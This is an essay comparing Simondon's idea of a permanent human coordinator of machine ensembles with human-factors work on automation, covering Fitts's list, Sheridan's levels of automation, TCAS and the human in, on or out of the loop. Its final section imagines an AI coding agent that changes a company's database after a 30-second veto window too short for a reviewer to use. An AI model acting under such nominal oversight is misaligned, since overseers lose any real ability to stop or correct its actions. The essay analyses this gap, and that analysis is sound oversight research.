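# Simondon's human coordinator and human-factors research on automation and oversight

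## Two accounts of what people are for beside automatic machines

Automation is the use of machines to do work, including adjusting the machines themselves, with little or no human action from moment to moment. Most large automatic installations still have people in them, and engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawmakers have given different accounts of what those people are for.

A railway control room is a typical case. One system works the signals and keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Another picks routes from the timetable, a third keeps the voltage in the overhead wires steady, and a fourth predicts arrival times for the station displays. Normally all four run without help while one person sits at a desk. That person may be there to take over when something breaks, to approve the most serious decisions, or to answer for an accident. They may also be there to coordinate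 the four systems, because even when each does its own job properly, somebody has to make them work together. How the desk should be designed and the person trained depends on which of these is the job.

Two bodies of work address what people are for beside automatic machines. The first is human-factors research, or ergonomics, the applied study of people working with machines. One of its founding texts, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), is a plan for air traffic control. The second is philosophical, and its main text is *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), by the French philosopher and psychologist Gilbert Simondon.

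### Feedback and the control loop

Both accounts start from machines that correct themselves through feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the summary of a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more changing systems, connected so that each influences the other. In an engineered system, the connection forms a control loop. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value and computes a correction, and an actuator applies the correction, which changes the next measurement.

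A household thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial and switches the boiler on or off. If someone opens a door and the air cools, the boiler comes on without anyone adjusting the thermostat. A timer would run the same boiler for the same hours whatever the weather, an arrangement engineers call "open loop".

Feedback control is much older than electronics. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces it to the float valves of Greek and Arab water clocks, and credits Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633) with the first independent European feedback system, a furnace whose thermometer worked a valve in the flue. The user could adjust the furnace's temperature by turning screws on the device. The most famous example is the steam-engine governor. In the late 1780s James Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, visited the Albion Mill in London and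 saw a spinning pendulum controlling the gap between the millstones. The firm then applied the same principle to its engines. Two weighted arms turn with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms sink and the valve opens.

The early governor had a defect that a line of algebra explains. Write *e* for the error, the wanted speed minus the actual speed, and *u* for the extra opening of the valve. The governor makes the one proportional to the other:

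*u* = *K* · *e*

A heavier load needs more steam, so *u* has to stay above zero for as long as the load lasts. Then *e* has to stay above zero too, and the engine settles a little below the wanted speed. Engineers of the time, as Bissell notes, held that such a governor could only "moderate" and could not "regulate". Friction in the mechanism could also set the speed swinging up and down, a fault known as hunting. Modern controllers commonly add two terms:

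*u* = *K*ₚ · *e* + *K*ᵢ · ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The middle term keeps growing until it has removed the lasting error. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it corrects for where the error is heading.

In all these devices, people are no longer part of the control loop, but they still choose the desired speed or temperature and the constants.

### Operating, supervising and arranging

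A stoker who watches a pressure gauge and moves the damper by hand is operating the furnace. His eyes, judgement and arms serve as sensor, controller and actuator. Anti-aircraft gunnery at the end of the 1930s worked the same way on a larger scale. According to Bissell, a typical system could need up to 14 operators to find the aircraft, measure its range, predict its position, and aim and fire the guns. Once a machine does the measuring, deciding and adjusting, the person who sets the goal and watches the result is supervising.

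Arranging several machines is another kind of work. Suppose an office has a heater that switches on below 22 degrees and a cooler that switches on above 20. At 21 degrees both run, and they can work against each other all day. A supervisor who inspects each machine separately finds nothing wrong, since each follows its own dial exactly. The problem is how the two settings interact, so to fix it someone has to look at both machines and understand how each responds.

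An engineer could add a third controller that stops the heater and cooler from running together. Somebody must still work out what that controller should do and fit it in with the other machines. The two literatures differ on whether this is a job for the designer, finished before the building opens, or for someone who stays in the role as long as the machines run.

### Human-factors research and Fitts's list

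Human-factors research grew out of wartime aviation. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field, Ohio, under Paul Fitts. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) collected a year of the branch's studies. Industrial psychologists had mostly selected and trained workers to suit existing machines, but Fitts and his colleagues wanted engineers to design machines around human abilities and limits.

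Their 1951 report was a research plan for the US Air Navigation Development Board, written by ten psychologists with Fitts as editor. In their view the decision to build any piece of equipment depends on one question: "What should men do and what should machines do?" They set out four possible answers for air traffic control:

- The system is fully automatic, and people only build and maintain it.
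- The system is automatic, and people monitor it and take over in an emergency.
- Semi-automatic machinery does most of the work, and people perform certain critical functions.
- People keep primary control, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them.

To help choose among these, Fitts and colleagues compared what people and machines were each good at. They set out the comparison in eleven short statements, which became known as Fitts's list.

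| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
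| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

The psychologists acknowledged that the evidence behind the entries was uneven. Some entries rested on measurements. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they were shown the ground instead. An autopilot would have responded much faster. Other entries rested on what the psychologists called informed opinion. For instance, they thought people might cope with overload better than machines. Disasters had stopped automatic telephone exchanges altogether, and informed people believed human switchboard operators could have put at least some calls through.

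The list became the usual starting point for function allocation, the part of system design in which designers decide which tasks go to people and which to machines. Read literally, it means giving each task to whichever does it better. The professional society HFES says that the distribution of functions is still the first concern of engineering psychologists, and that people usually perform their share best with machine assistance.

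Fitts and colleagues qualified the literal rule, noting that a design also has to take account of cost, training and the length of a working life. Many controllers had told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job. They also foresaw that pilots who relied on automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand. They doubted the arrangement that now seems most natural, in which people monitor machines. They argued that people are on the whole poor monitors, so in matters of safety machines should monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Their precedent was the railways, which had long ago given people the job of moving traffic along and given automatic machines the main job of preventing collisions.

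The comparison's weakness is that it measures people against the machines of a given year, so a role that depends on people being better at some task lasts only until someone builds a better machine. Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. In 1951 they listed inductive reasoning as a human strength because no machine could do it, but machine learning systems now can. By 1962 Fitts considered the attempt to make a list a trap. He reasoned that once psychologists fully understand how a person performs a function, they have a model from which engineers should be able to build a machine to perform it.

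### Simondon and the machines as a group

Simondon (1924–1989) taught philosophy and physics at a lycée in Tours from 1948 to 1955 and ran an experimental technology workshop there from 1953, according to a talk published by Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers. In 1958 he defended two doctoral theses, and the secondary one, on technical objects, was published as a book the same year. He then taught psychology at Poitiers, where he created an experimental psychology laboratory, and later at the Sorbonne, until persistent mental suffering ended his career early in 1983 (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023, *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*).

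Simondon's central claim about people and machines is that the most advanced machines are open, meaning that outside information can change what they do, and that a group of open machines needs a human being as its permanent organizer. This sense of "open" differs from the engineering term "open loop", which describes a system that takes no account of its own results. The timer-driven boiler is an open-loop system, but Simondon would call it closed because it doesn't respond to outside information.

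In function allocation, Fitts compares a human and a machine for one task at a time, while Simondon starts with a set of machines and asks what makes them work together. Fitts's list has no entry for that. The contrast is less sharp in the rest of the 1951 report, where Fitts and colleagues considered ground controllers the logical people to plan and coordinate the flow of traffic, because they receive weather reports, traffic loads and schedules from a wide area. But their reason was that the best-informed person should decide, which could one day favour a computer, whereas Simondon defines the human role itself as coordination.

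The two even had the same workplaces in mind. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reproduce, Simondon names the railway traffic centre and the airfield control tower among the key points of a technical network, places that command respect because of their position in it.

### Two literatures that seldom meet

The main events in this history fall over seven decades:

- **1951:** Fitts and colleagues publish their list.
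- **1958:** Simondon publishes his book on technical objects.
- **1978:** The American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank publish a ten-level scale of how much a computer does and how much say the person keeps.
- **1983:** The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes the "ironies of automation", among them that automating the easy parts of a job can leave the operator with the hard ones.
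- **From 2012:** Governments and campaigners argue over autonomous weapons, and a demand for "meaningful human control" comes out of the dispute.
- **2024:** The European Union adopts its AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

Simondon and the human-factors researchers rarely cite each other, partly because of language. *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* says that Simondon's *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* remained little known and seldom quoted because it long had no full English translation. Ninian Mellamphy translated part of it at the University of Western Ontario in 1980, but a full translation did not appear until the 2010s.

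Language cannot be the full explanation, though, because France had its own ergonomists. Faverge, Leplat and Guiguet published *L'adaptation de la machine à l'homme* ("Adapting the machine to man") in 1958, the same year as Simondon's book, and the French national railway was among the first organizations to take up the new approach, according to an introduction to ergonomics on Éduscol. Simondon, a psychologist with a laboratory, worked in a neighbouring field. The ergonomists wanted to fit machines to the people who used them, whereas Simondon wanted general culture to include an understanding of machines and hoped for a new kind of engineer, a "sociologist or psychologist of machines". Some French researchers in ergonomics and management have recently begun to read him, but most of the comparison still has to be reconstructed from texts that were not written in reply to one another.

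Read side by side, those texts part on three points.

One difference between the two accounts is whether the human is needed permanently. Simondon defines the organizer as permanent, while an ability stays on the human side of Fitts's list only until a machine surpasses people at it.

They also differ over where in the system the person should act. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a person's control over a task, such as approving or stopping what a computer proposes. Simondon places the person among the machines, adjusting how they work together.

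The two accounts also differ on what the person must understand. Fitts and colleagues hold that a controller who has to step in during an emergency needs an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. Simondon requires the person to know how the machines work and how each affects the others. A controller could follow every aircraft on the screen without knowing this.

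## Simondon's claim that open machines need a human organizer

Simondon makes his claim about the permanent organizer in the introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, where he attacks a popular view of progress. Admirers of machines, he writes, rank a machine by how automatic it is and expect that with enough automatism engineers could join all machines into "a machine of all machines". Simondon replies that automatism is "a rather low degree of technical perfection". The passage, which Crevoisier and Widmaier reproduce, is about a page long. Most of the support for the human organizer comes from a separate note on individuation, Simondon's term for the process by which something becomes a distinct individual.

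### Automatism and the margin of indeterminacy

Simondon uses "automatism" to mean operation that follows a predetermined course and takes in no information from outside. He objects to it on technical grounds, because builders who make a machine automatic have to give up many of its possible functions and uses, and the resulting closed machine can produce only crude results. Factories automate anyway, for reasons he considers more economic and social than technical.

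Simondon's main thesis, on individuation, uses an example from woodworking to show what can be lost through automatism. A carpenter pushing a plane can feel whether the shaving lifts cleanly or begins to roughen, a sign that the hand is moving against the grain. The drawknife, a blade pulled with both hands, does excellent work because the hands alone guide it and keep receiving signals from the wood. The mechanical saw and the lathe follow a path set by the machine, and in the extract that Crevoisier and Widmaier print, Simondon says they do violence to the wood.

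A more advanced machine has what Simondon calls a margin of indeterminacy, meaning that its builders leave part of its operation unfixed and outside information settles that part while the machine runs. Machines can be open to different degrees. A boiler on a timer has no such margin, while one on a thermostat has a narrow margin because it responds only to room temperature and will keep heating an empty house when the family is on holiday.

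The margin is also different from randomness. Simondon places information "halfway between pure chance and absolute regularity" (English translation, quoted in *The Secret Life of Machines*, a blogger's 2023 reading notes on the book). A signal could not alter what a machine did if the machine always did the same thing, and it would make no recognizable difference if the machine behaved completely at random. A signal informs a machine only as a variation on some form the machine already has, the way a thermostat responds to changes in the one quantity it measures.

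Simondon's argument about the human organizer depends on openness to information, but he also uses "open" in a sense to do with repair. In a text on the psychology and sociology of technology, he calls an object closed if it is complete on the day it goes on sale and can only wear out afterwards, while an open object stays partly under construction. He says that a locomotive outlasts a car because workshops overhaul it periodically and can repair it piece by piece. A machine can be open in one sense and closed in the other. For example, a sealed telephone responds to many signals, but its owner may be unable to replace the battery.

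Another passage in the book seems to conflict with this. Simondon writes that as a technical object develops, its causes and effects increasingly circulate inside it, and the system closes. Lamarre (2012), in *Humans and Machines*, argues that this development still makes a machine more open. An inventor's first design, made for a single task, is rigid. As the parts take on several functions and begin to regulate each other, the machine becomes able to work with its surroundings. Simondon's wording supports this reading, because he adds that once an object no longer needs the protection of the laboratory or workshop, its relations with other objects come to regulate it.

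### The technical ensemble and its conductor

A technical ensemble is a set of machines working together, such as a factory or a rail network. When machines respond to information, what one does can change what another does. Simondon holds that this sensitivity to information does far more to make an ensemble possible than any increase in automatism. Closed machines can run in sequence, but they cannot adjust to one another.

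Simondon denies that an ensemble of machines ever becomes one large machine. *The Secret Life of Machines* quotes him as writing that no machine of all machines exists, but "there can be a thought that encompasses all machines". So the ensemble depends for its unity on a person who understands how its machines relate to one another. Simondon (2017, trans. Malaspina and Rogove) reserves the name "technological attitude" for looking after "the correlation of technical beings among each other" as well as their use.

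He contrasts two pictures of this person. One is the overseer of a troop of slaves, who stands above the machines, gives orders and checks that they obey. Simondon traces this picture to a fear that machines will rebel. In *Épigraphe* (1958), a page from the book, later reprinted in a collection, he writes that educated people treat machines as mere assemblages of matter with a use. Yet they also imagine machines as robots with hostile intentions, and think that enslaving them is a sure way to prevent rebellion. Simondon answers that this robot is imaginary and no more a machine than a statue is a living being, so the overseer is guarding against a danger that doesn't exist. He also remarks elsewhere that a person can command a machine and still remain outside what it does.

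Simondon also says that machines need their organizer as musicians need the conductor of an orchestra. The players already know how to play, and the conductor doesn't play for them. The conductor gives them a common tempo and balance, which no player can judge well from one chair. Taken literally, the comparison is weaker than his claim, because some orchestras play without a conductor. Their players listen to each other and agree on an interpretation. Simondon thinks machines cannot do the equivalent, so his case has to rest on that difference.

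At the end of the book, Simondon describes human beings as inventors of technical objects and as living beings who can solve "problems of compatibility" between machines. If they were by nature bearers of tools, he argues, machines that carry tools would be their competitors. The person works among the machines, at their level, and "makes them compatible" more than governs them. Lamarre takes this position literally, saying that the human belongs between machines but that modern workers mostly find themselves over or under them.

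### Questions and problems

In the supplementary note on individuation, Simondon argues that another machine couldn't do the coordinating because a machine has questions to resolve but no problems. Bardin (2019) dates the note to the same time as the two theses, and Alombert reprints the relevant pages in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*.

For Simondon, a question, such as adding a column of figures, is posed in terms the machine can already handle, and answering it doesn't change those terms. He says all machines are like calculating machines in this respect, because their basic rules stay fixed throughout an operation and the result does not change them. A problem includes the person solving it as one of its terms. Part of what doesn't fit is the person's own aims or way of organizing experience, which the person changes to solve the problem.

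A feedback machine acts to reduce the error between its current state and a given goal. According to Simondon, a person can also face a mismatch between two goals, one already built into how the person lives and the other implicit in new information that seems important but doesn't yet make sense. Reducing the error relative to a given goal cannot settle which goal to have.

Simondon considers a possible counterexample, a machine that adjusts its own goal-seeking. In this machine, one control mechanism regulates another, so that the machine uses the results of earlier stages as data. He grants that such a machine adapts, but says it does so by steadily reducing its margin of indeterminacy to fit its surroundings. He calls this *dressage*, the French word for training an animal. Training makes behaviour more stereotyped and ties it more closely to one environment.

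Learning (*apprentissage*), by contrast, makes a being better able to cope with different environments, because it enriches the symbols and habits of response through which that being takes in experience. Simondon holds that learning proceeds by jumps. Information that doesn't fit accumulates until the individual reorganizes its own structure to accommodate it, a change he calls a conversion. An automaton never undergoes a conversion, because its structure determines in advance what kind of information it can acquire. Any information it acquires already fits that structure and only needs to be stored.

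The same distinction explains why he rejects the idea that machines are slaves. He writes that a technical object is "more than a tool and less than a slave". He argues that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. A malfunctioning machine can behave much like a mad person or animal, but it is not in revolt, because revolt is a deep change of purpose.

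The note is hard to reconcile with the book's introduction. In the introduction, automatism is a low degree of perfection, while in the note a machine is more perfect the better its automatism lets it regulate itself towards a predetermined end. Simondon may be using two measures: how well a machine serves a fixed purpose, and how many uses and connections it keeps available. If so, the two texts together suggest a reason for a permanent organizer that he does not state. Machines that adapt by themselves use up their margin, so somebody has to keep reopening it, or the ensemble will settle into a pattern that suits only the conditions it has already encountered.

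### The argument in steps

Put together, the introduction, the end of the book and the note yield this argument:

1. A purely automatic machine follows a predetermined course, and its builders achieve this by giving up other possible uses.
2. A machine is more advanced technically when it keeps a margin of indeterminacy, through which outside information can change what it does.
3. Machines can adjust to one another only if they have such a margin, so an ensemble in the full sense consists of open machines.
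4. Open machines that adjust to one another come into conflicts that their separate designs do not settle, and new conflicts keep arising as conditions change.
5. Some of these conflicts are problems, which means that resolving them takes a change in what the machines are for or in how they fit together.
6. A machine can answer questions within its given ends and structure, but it cannot revise either.
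7. Human beings can revise ends and structures, including their own.
8. An ensemble of open machines therefore needs a human organizer for as long as it runs.

Simondon argues for steps 1 to 3 in the introduction and for steps 6 and 7 in the note. He relies on steps 4 and 5, which connect these two arguments, when he speaks of problems of compatibility. But the passages quoted here do not show that such problems keep arising, or that they are problems in the note's strict sense.

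### A railway control room, step by step

The following case is invented, because Simondon does not analyse how a railway traffic centre runs. It is set in the control room described earlier, which has separate systems for signals, routes, voltage and arrival times.

If the route-setting system follows only the timetable, it sets the junction for the express at 18:05, whether or not the express is there. When the express runs twenty minutes late, a local train waits for it at a red light. This is automatism, and the use it gives up is directing trains on days when the timetable fails (step 1).

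Engineers then let reports of train positions change only the order in which trains cross the junction, so no report can put two trains on the same stretch of track. The system now has a margin of indeterminacy (step 2). It can also use forecasts from the arrival-time system, while the voltage system responds to the number of trains drawing power. The four systems have become an ensemble (step 3).

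One evening a fault closes the main line for forty minutes. When the line reopens, the route-setting system releases five waiting trains close together, because that recovers the most time. All five accelerate at once, the voltage sags, and the voltage system limits the power each train may draw, so the trains run slower than forecast. The arrival-time system then revises its forecasts, and the route-setting system reorders the trains and bunches them again, with each system working as its designers intended (step 4).

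A machine could handle this much. If an engineer tells the route-setting system how much power is available, finding the best order becomes a question in Simondon's sense, meaning a calculation with a fixed measure of success, such as total minutes of delay.

But that measure may be wrong for the evening. The last ferry leaves the coastal terminus at 22:00, and the train order with the fewest minutes of delay would make two hundred passengers on one train miss it. None of the four systems has any data about ferries, and an overseer checking whether each system obeyed its instructions would find nothing to correct. The coordinator decides that getting those passengers home matters more than minimizing delay. She holds back two nearly empty trains so that the full one has enough power to run at speed, and she telephones the ferry company. She has changed the ensemble's purpose for that evening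 and how its parts fit together (steps 5 to 7).

The next month, engineers can add ferry times to the software. The system will then handle the same situation without her, and what was a problem will have become a question. Simondon could answer that people made the change, and that another situation will arise that the software does not represent. That is plausible for a railway, but it shows only that people have to come back from time to time, perhaps as designers in an office. His conclusion that an organizer must be present throughout requires a stronger form of step 4, in which unforeseen conflicts come too often and too fast to wait for a redesign. Whether they do will vary from one ensemble to another, and Simondon offers no way to tell.

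### Three readings of "permanent"

How serious that gap is depends on whether step 8 states a practical requirement or a logical one. Simondon's French verb, *supposer* (to presuppose), can express either.

Simondon may be describing what machines are able to do. He accuses the admirers of automatism of going beyond "what experience shows", and his note relies on the fact that an automaton's structure stays the same while it runs. If so, a machine that reorganized its own structure and revised its own ends would refute his claim, because it would make the human organizer replaceable. It is debatable whether some AI systems now do part of this.

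Simondon may instead be defining his terms. *The Secret Life of Machines* takes this view, calling the contrast between machines and living things "not so much an observation as a definition". On this reading, being alive means being able to set new goals, which a machine by definition cannot do. Simondon also holds that an ensemble has something alive in it and that only human beings can supply its integrating function. His standard of technical perfection also builds in the need for a human, because he counts a machine as advanced only if it is open and describes open machines as needing an organizer. No invention could then refute him, since a device that revised its own ends would not be a machine in his sense. But his claim would also no longer settle whether a control room needs a human operator, because such a device might do the job.

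The third possibility is that Simondon is saying what people ought to do. He gives philosophy a duty towards technical objects comparable to the part it played in abolishing slavery. De Vries, Feenberg and De Boever, in *Book Symposium on The Philosophy of Simondon*, quote him as writing that in the authentic relation "man must be the being that the machine completes". On this reading, people should keep the organizer's role even if a more capable machine could take it over. That norm needs a reason. Simondon holds that the strongest cause of alienation in the modern world is ignorance of machines, which he wanted to remedy through a technical culture taught to everyone. This is a good reason for people to understand machines, but a weaker reason for putting a person in charge of an ensemble that would run better without one.

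The texts contain all three claims, and the note is closest to a definition. Simondon says there that no outward resemblance can hide the difference between a machine's self-adaptation and a human conversion, so watching what a machine does can't settle the matter. But his reason, that an automaton doesn't change its structure, is a claim about mechanisms that engineers can check. The claim about capability is the useful one for deciding how to staff a control room, and the only one of the three that a new machine could disprove.

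### Economic power and the organization of work

A conductor's employer can also limit what she does. The coordinator in the railway example could hold back two trains only because the railway allowed it. A company that pays a fine for every minute of delay might forbid this, however well she understood the four systems.

*Introduction to Simondon*, which presents Simondon's 1965 essay "Culture and Technics" in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, criticizes him for taking a position of power for granted in his plan for technical education, and for a certain faith that political institutions are neutral between conflicting social groups. It suggests that in the decades since, global capitalism may have taught people to adapt passively to mass consumption and technocratic management, which is nearly the opposite of what he hoped for.

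Simondon did not ignore economics. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reproduce, he says he is not denying economic alienation. He suspects that what Marx described is one form of a more basic alienation that lies in work itself, where a person operates a machine without carrying on the activity that invented it. A change of ownership would then not be enough to end this alienation. Simondon wanted a social and economic system in which the user of a machine also owns, chooses and maintains it.

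*Introduction to Simondon* criticises Simondon but also offers a stronger defence. Simondon separates technical activity from the demand for productivity, and he treats the reduction of technical activity to labour as historical rather than inherent in machines. Freed from that demand, technology has an inventive and "anti-conservative" power. Daechsel (2021), in *Simondon's Technical Culture and a Politics of Problems*, likewise considers the call for a technical culture timely. Lamarre is more cautious about politics. He argues that taking part in technical activity as an equal does not guarantee political equality, but that political equality does not work in practice without such participation.

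These replies answer the charge that Simondon overlooked the economy. They also give him a standard for criticizing a workplace, which is whether the people who run its machines can understand and change them. But they do not answer the narrower complaint about power, because he names no right or institution that would let a coordinator insist on a change her employer does not want. For example, a railway could teach its controller how the four systems interact and still forbid her to hold a train.

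## Sheridan's levels of automation and the human in, on or out of the loop

People can have more or less control over a machine, but Simondon had no vocabulary for these degrees of control. Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed one in the 1970s while working on robot arms for the sea floor.

### Supervisory control

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces remotely operated arms to Argonne National Laboratory in the 1940s, where Ray Goertz built pairs of linked mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. An operator outside the sealed cell moved one arm, and the other copied the movement inside. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkage, and television let the operator work from any distance. The US Navy and offshore companies then fitted such arms to undersea vehicles to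 do the work of divers.

Distance brought delay. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so an acoustic signal takes two seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres down, and the reply takes another two. An operator steering by joystick sees the effect of each movement four seconds late, and anyone who keeps correcting during those seconds will overshoot. Operators therefore make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. If a task takes *N* moves and the round trip takes *d* seconds, the waiting alone adds

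*T* = *N* · *d*

Fifty moves at four seconds each cost 200 seconds of waiting.

Supervisory control shortens the wait by reducing *N*. The person sends a goal, and a computer at the far end uses its own sensors to close the control loop. If five commands replace the fifty moves, the total wait falls to 20 seconds. Sheridan notes that this also helps when there is no delay, because an arm about to drop something has to react faster than a distant operator can. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that are otherwise under automatic control.

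An MIT system called SUPERMAN provides an example of such a command. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the arm to the nut and records the position. The program then closes the gripper, makes a half turn and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a set level, the nut is still on the thread, so the gripper lets go, returns and turns again. Otherwise, the nut is free and the program ends. The operator doesn't have to specify the number of turns, and can take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. Brooks and Sheridan found in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that working this way improved performance in most of the cases they tested.

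Sheridan came to divide the supervisor's work into five roles:

- **Plan:** decide what the machine should do and within what limits, perhaps after trying the commands on a simulator.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions the computer can carry out, as the operator does by recording the position of the nut.
- **Monitor:** watch the displays for signs that the work is going wrong.
- **Intervene:** stop the machine, take over by hand or give it new instructions.
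- **Learn:** use the record of what happened to plan better next time.

The person does the learning. For example, a supervisor who finds that the gripper keeps slipping on corroded nuts will set a firmer grip for the next job.

Sheridan's model for this is a human boss with a human subordinate. The boss states goals and constraints, and the subordinate reports progress and difficulties. The boss resembles the overseer Simondon objected to, but Sheridan did not share the fear that Simondon saw behind that figure. Sheridan called it "simplistic, unproductive and self-defeating" to pose the problem as humans versus robots, and wanted research on how the two could cooperate. His supervisor also rewrites the machine's instructions, which takes some knowledge of how it works. The main difference from Simondon's coordinator is that Sheridan's supervisor directs one or more machines towards completing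 tasks, while the coordinator attends to how the machines affect one another.

### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out their scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. The scale lists ten ways to divide a single decision, such as which way to move a vehicle's arm, between a person and a computer.

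| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps work out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps work out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Does it or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
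| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time, then carries it out | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report | Nothing |

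The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. If the person doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same, and only what the person finds out changes. The ten levels therefore combine two quantities that a designer could vary separately, authority over the action and access to information about it. For example, no level describes a system that waits for approval but shows its approver almost nothing.

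The scale also leaves out shared control, in which the person and the computer work on a task together. For example, an operator might steer a robot arm by hand while the computer holds its grip steady. Sheridan's own group distinguished this from traded control, in which either the person or the computer has the task at any one time, and most of the ten levels describe traded control.

### Four stages instead of one

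A single automation level for a whole system leaves out a lot, because a machine can do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

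The collision-avoidance system in airliners, known as TCAS, has a different level at almost every stage.

1. **Acquiring information.** About once a second the equipment queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their range and altitude from the replies. The crew takes no part, so this stage is almost fully automatic.
2. **Analysing it.** The computer estimates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. If one looks likely to come too near, the crew hears a warning to look for traffic, typically 20 to 48 seconds ahead. This stage is highly automatic too, though the pilots can also look out of the window.
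3. **Deciding.** At roughly 15 to 35 seconds the computer selects one manoeuvre, such as a climb. If the other aircraft has the same equipment, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. On the 1978 scale this is level 4, where the computer selects and the person acts or doesn't.
4. **Acting.** In most airliners the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. Some Airbus models can fly it on the autopilot, which the pilot can disconnect, and that moves this stage alone up to about level 6.

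International rules complicate the third stage. TCAS is designed only to give advice, but the rules require pilots to follow it at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is sensible, because a pilot who chose freely might choose the same direction as the other aircraft. But it also means that nobody can tell how much authority the pilot really has by looking only at the equipment.

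Parasuraman and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the levels, which designers repeat until the levels no longer need changing. The designer picks a level for each stage and first considers how it will affect operators' workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), tendency to trust the machine too much, and skills. If the effects are bad, the designer must change the level. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The procedure produces a range of acceptable levels for each stage.

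The procedure tends to favour a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, and less in deciding, when errors have serious consequences and a person may have to take over. It allows more automated decision-making when the person would have no time to respond. The model relies heavily on evidence from Bainbridge and later experimenters about how each level of automation affects operators.

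Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work instead of simply removing it, and can create new demands for coordination. Their view is close to Simondon's, but their model treats coordination as a drawback of automation to weigh against its benefits, while he sees it as people's main role.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" is the control loop. Engineers first used the phrase for systems in which a person was part of that loop, as the anti-aircraft gunners were. The division into in, on and out of the loop became common through military robotics. The US Air Force's 2009 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* predicted that people would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring decisions that machines carried out.

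Human Rights Watch made the terms central to the argument over armed robots in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It sorted the robots by whether they can select targets and use force only on a human command, under a human who can override them, or without any human input. The same week, the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons that made a similar division under other names. The directive distinguished semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets themselves. It also defined human-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can halt an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

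Outside weapons, two tests define the terms exactly. The first is whether the machine can act if nobody does anything. If it can't, a person is in the loop. If it can, the second test is whether somebody could still stop or change the action in time. If so, that person is on the loop, and if not, people are out of the loop. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of the process, which can happen even to someone who formally approves every action.

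Levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop, and level 6 puts the person on the loop. At level 7, the person's position depends on what the machine does before it reports. The person is out of the loop if the machine makes one irreversible move and then reports it, but on the loop if it makes a series of small moves and reports each one, because the person can stop the series. Levels 8 to 10 normally leave the person out of the loop, although someone at level 8 who keeps asking for reports might catch a slow process before it does damage.

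The labels also need to specify which function they refer to. When a pilot picks a target and fires a homing missile that nobody can recall, the pilot is in the loop for choosing the target but out of it for steering the missile.

### A veto too short to use

Suppose an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself, is about to change the structure of a company's customer database. It posts a notice and proceeds after 30 seconds unless an engineer objects. On paper the engineer is on the loop. To use the veto, though, she has to notice the message, understand the change, decide and press the button:

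*t*(needed) = *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act)

If she takes 20 seconds to notice the message and four minutes to read the code, she needs more than eight times as long as the window allows. She can block every change unread or let every change through, and either way her judgement of a change does not affect what happens to it.

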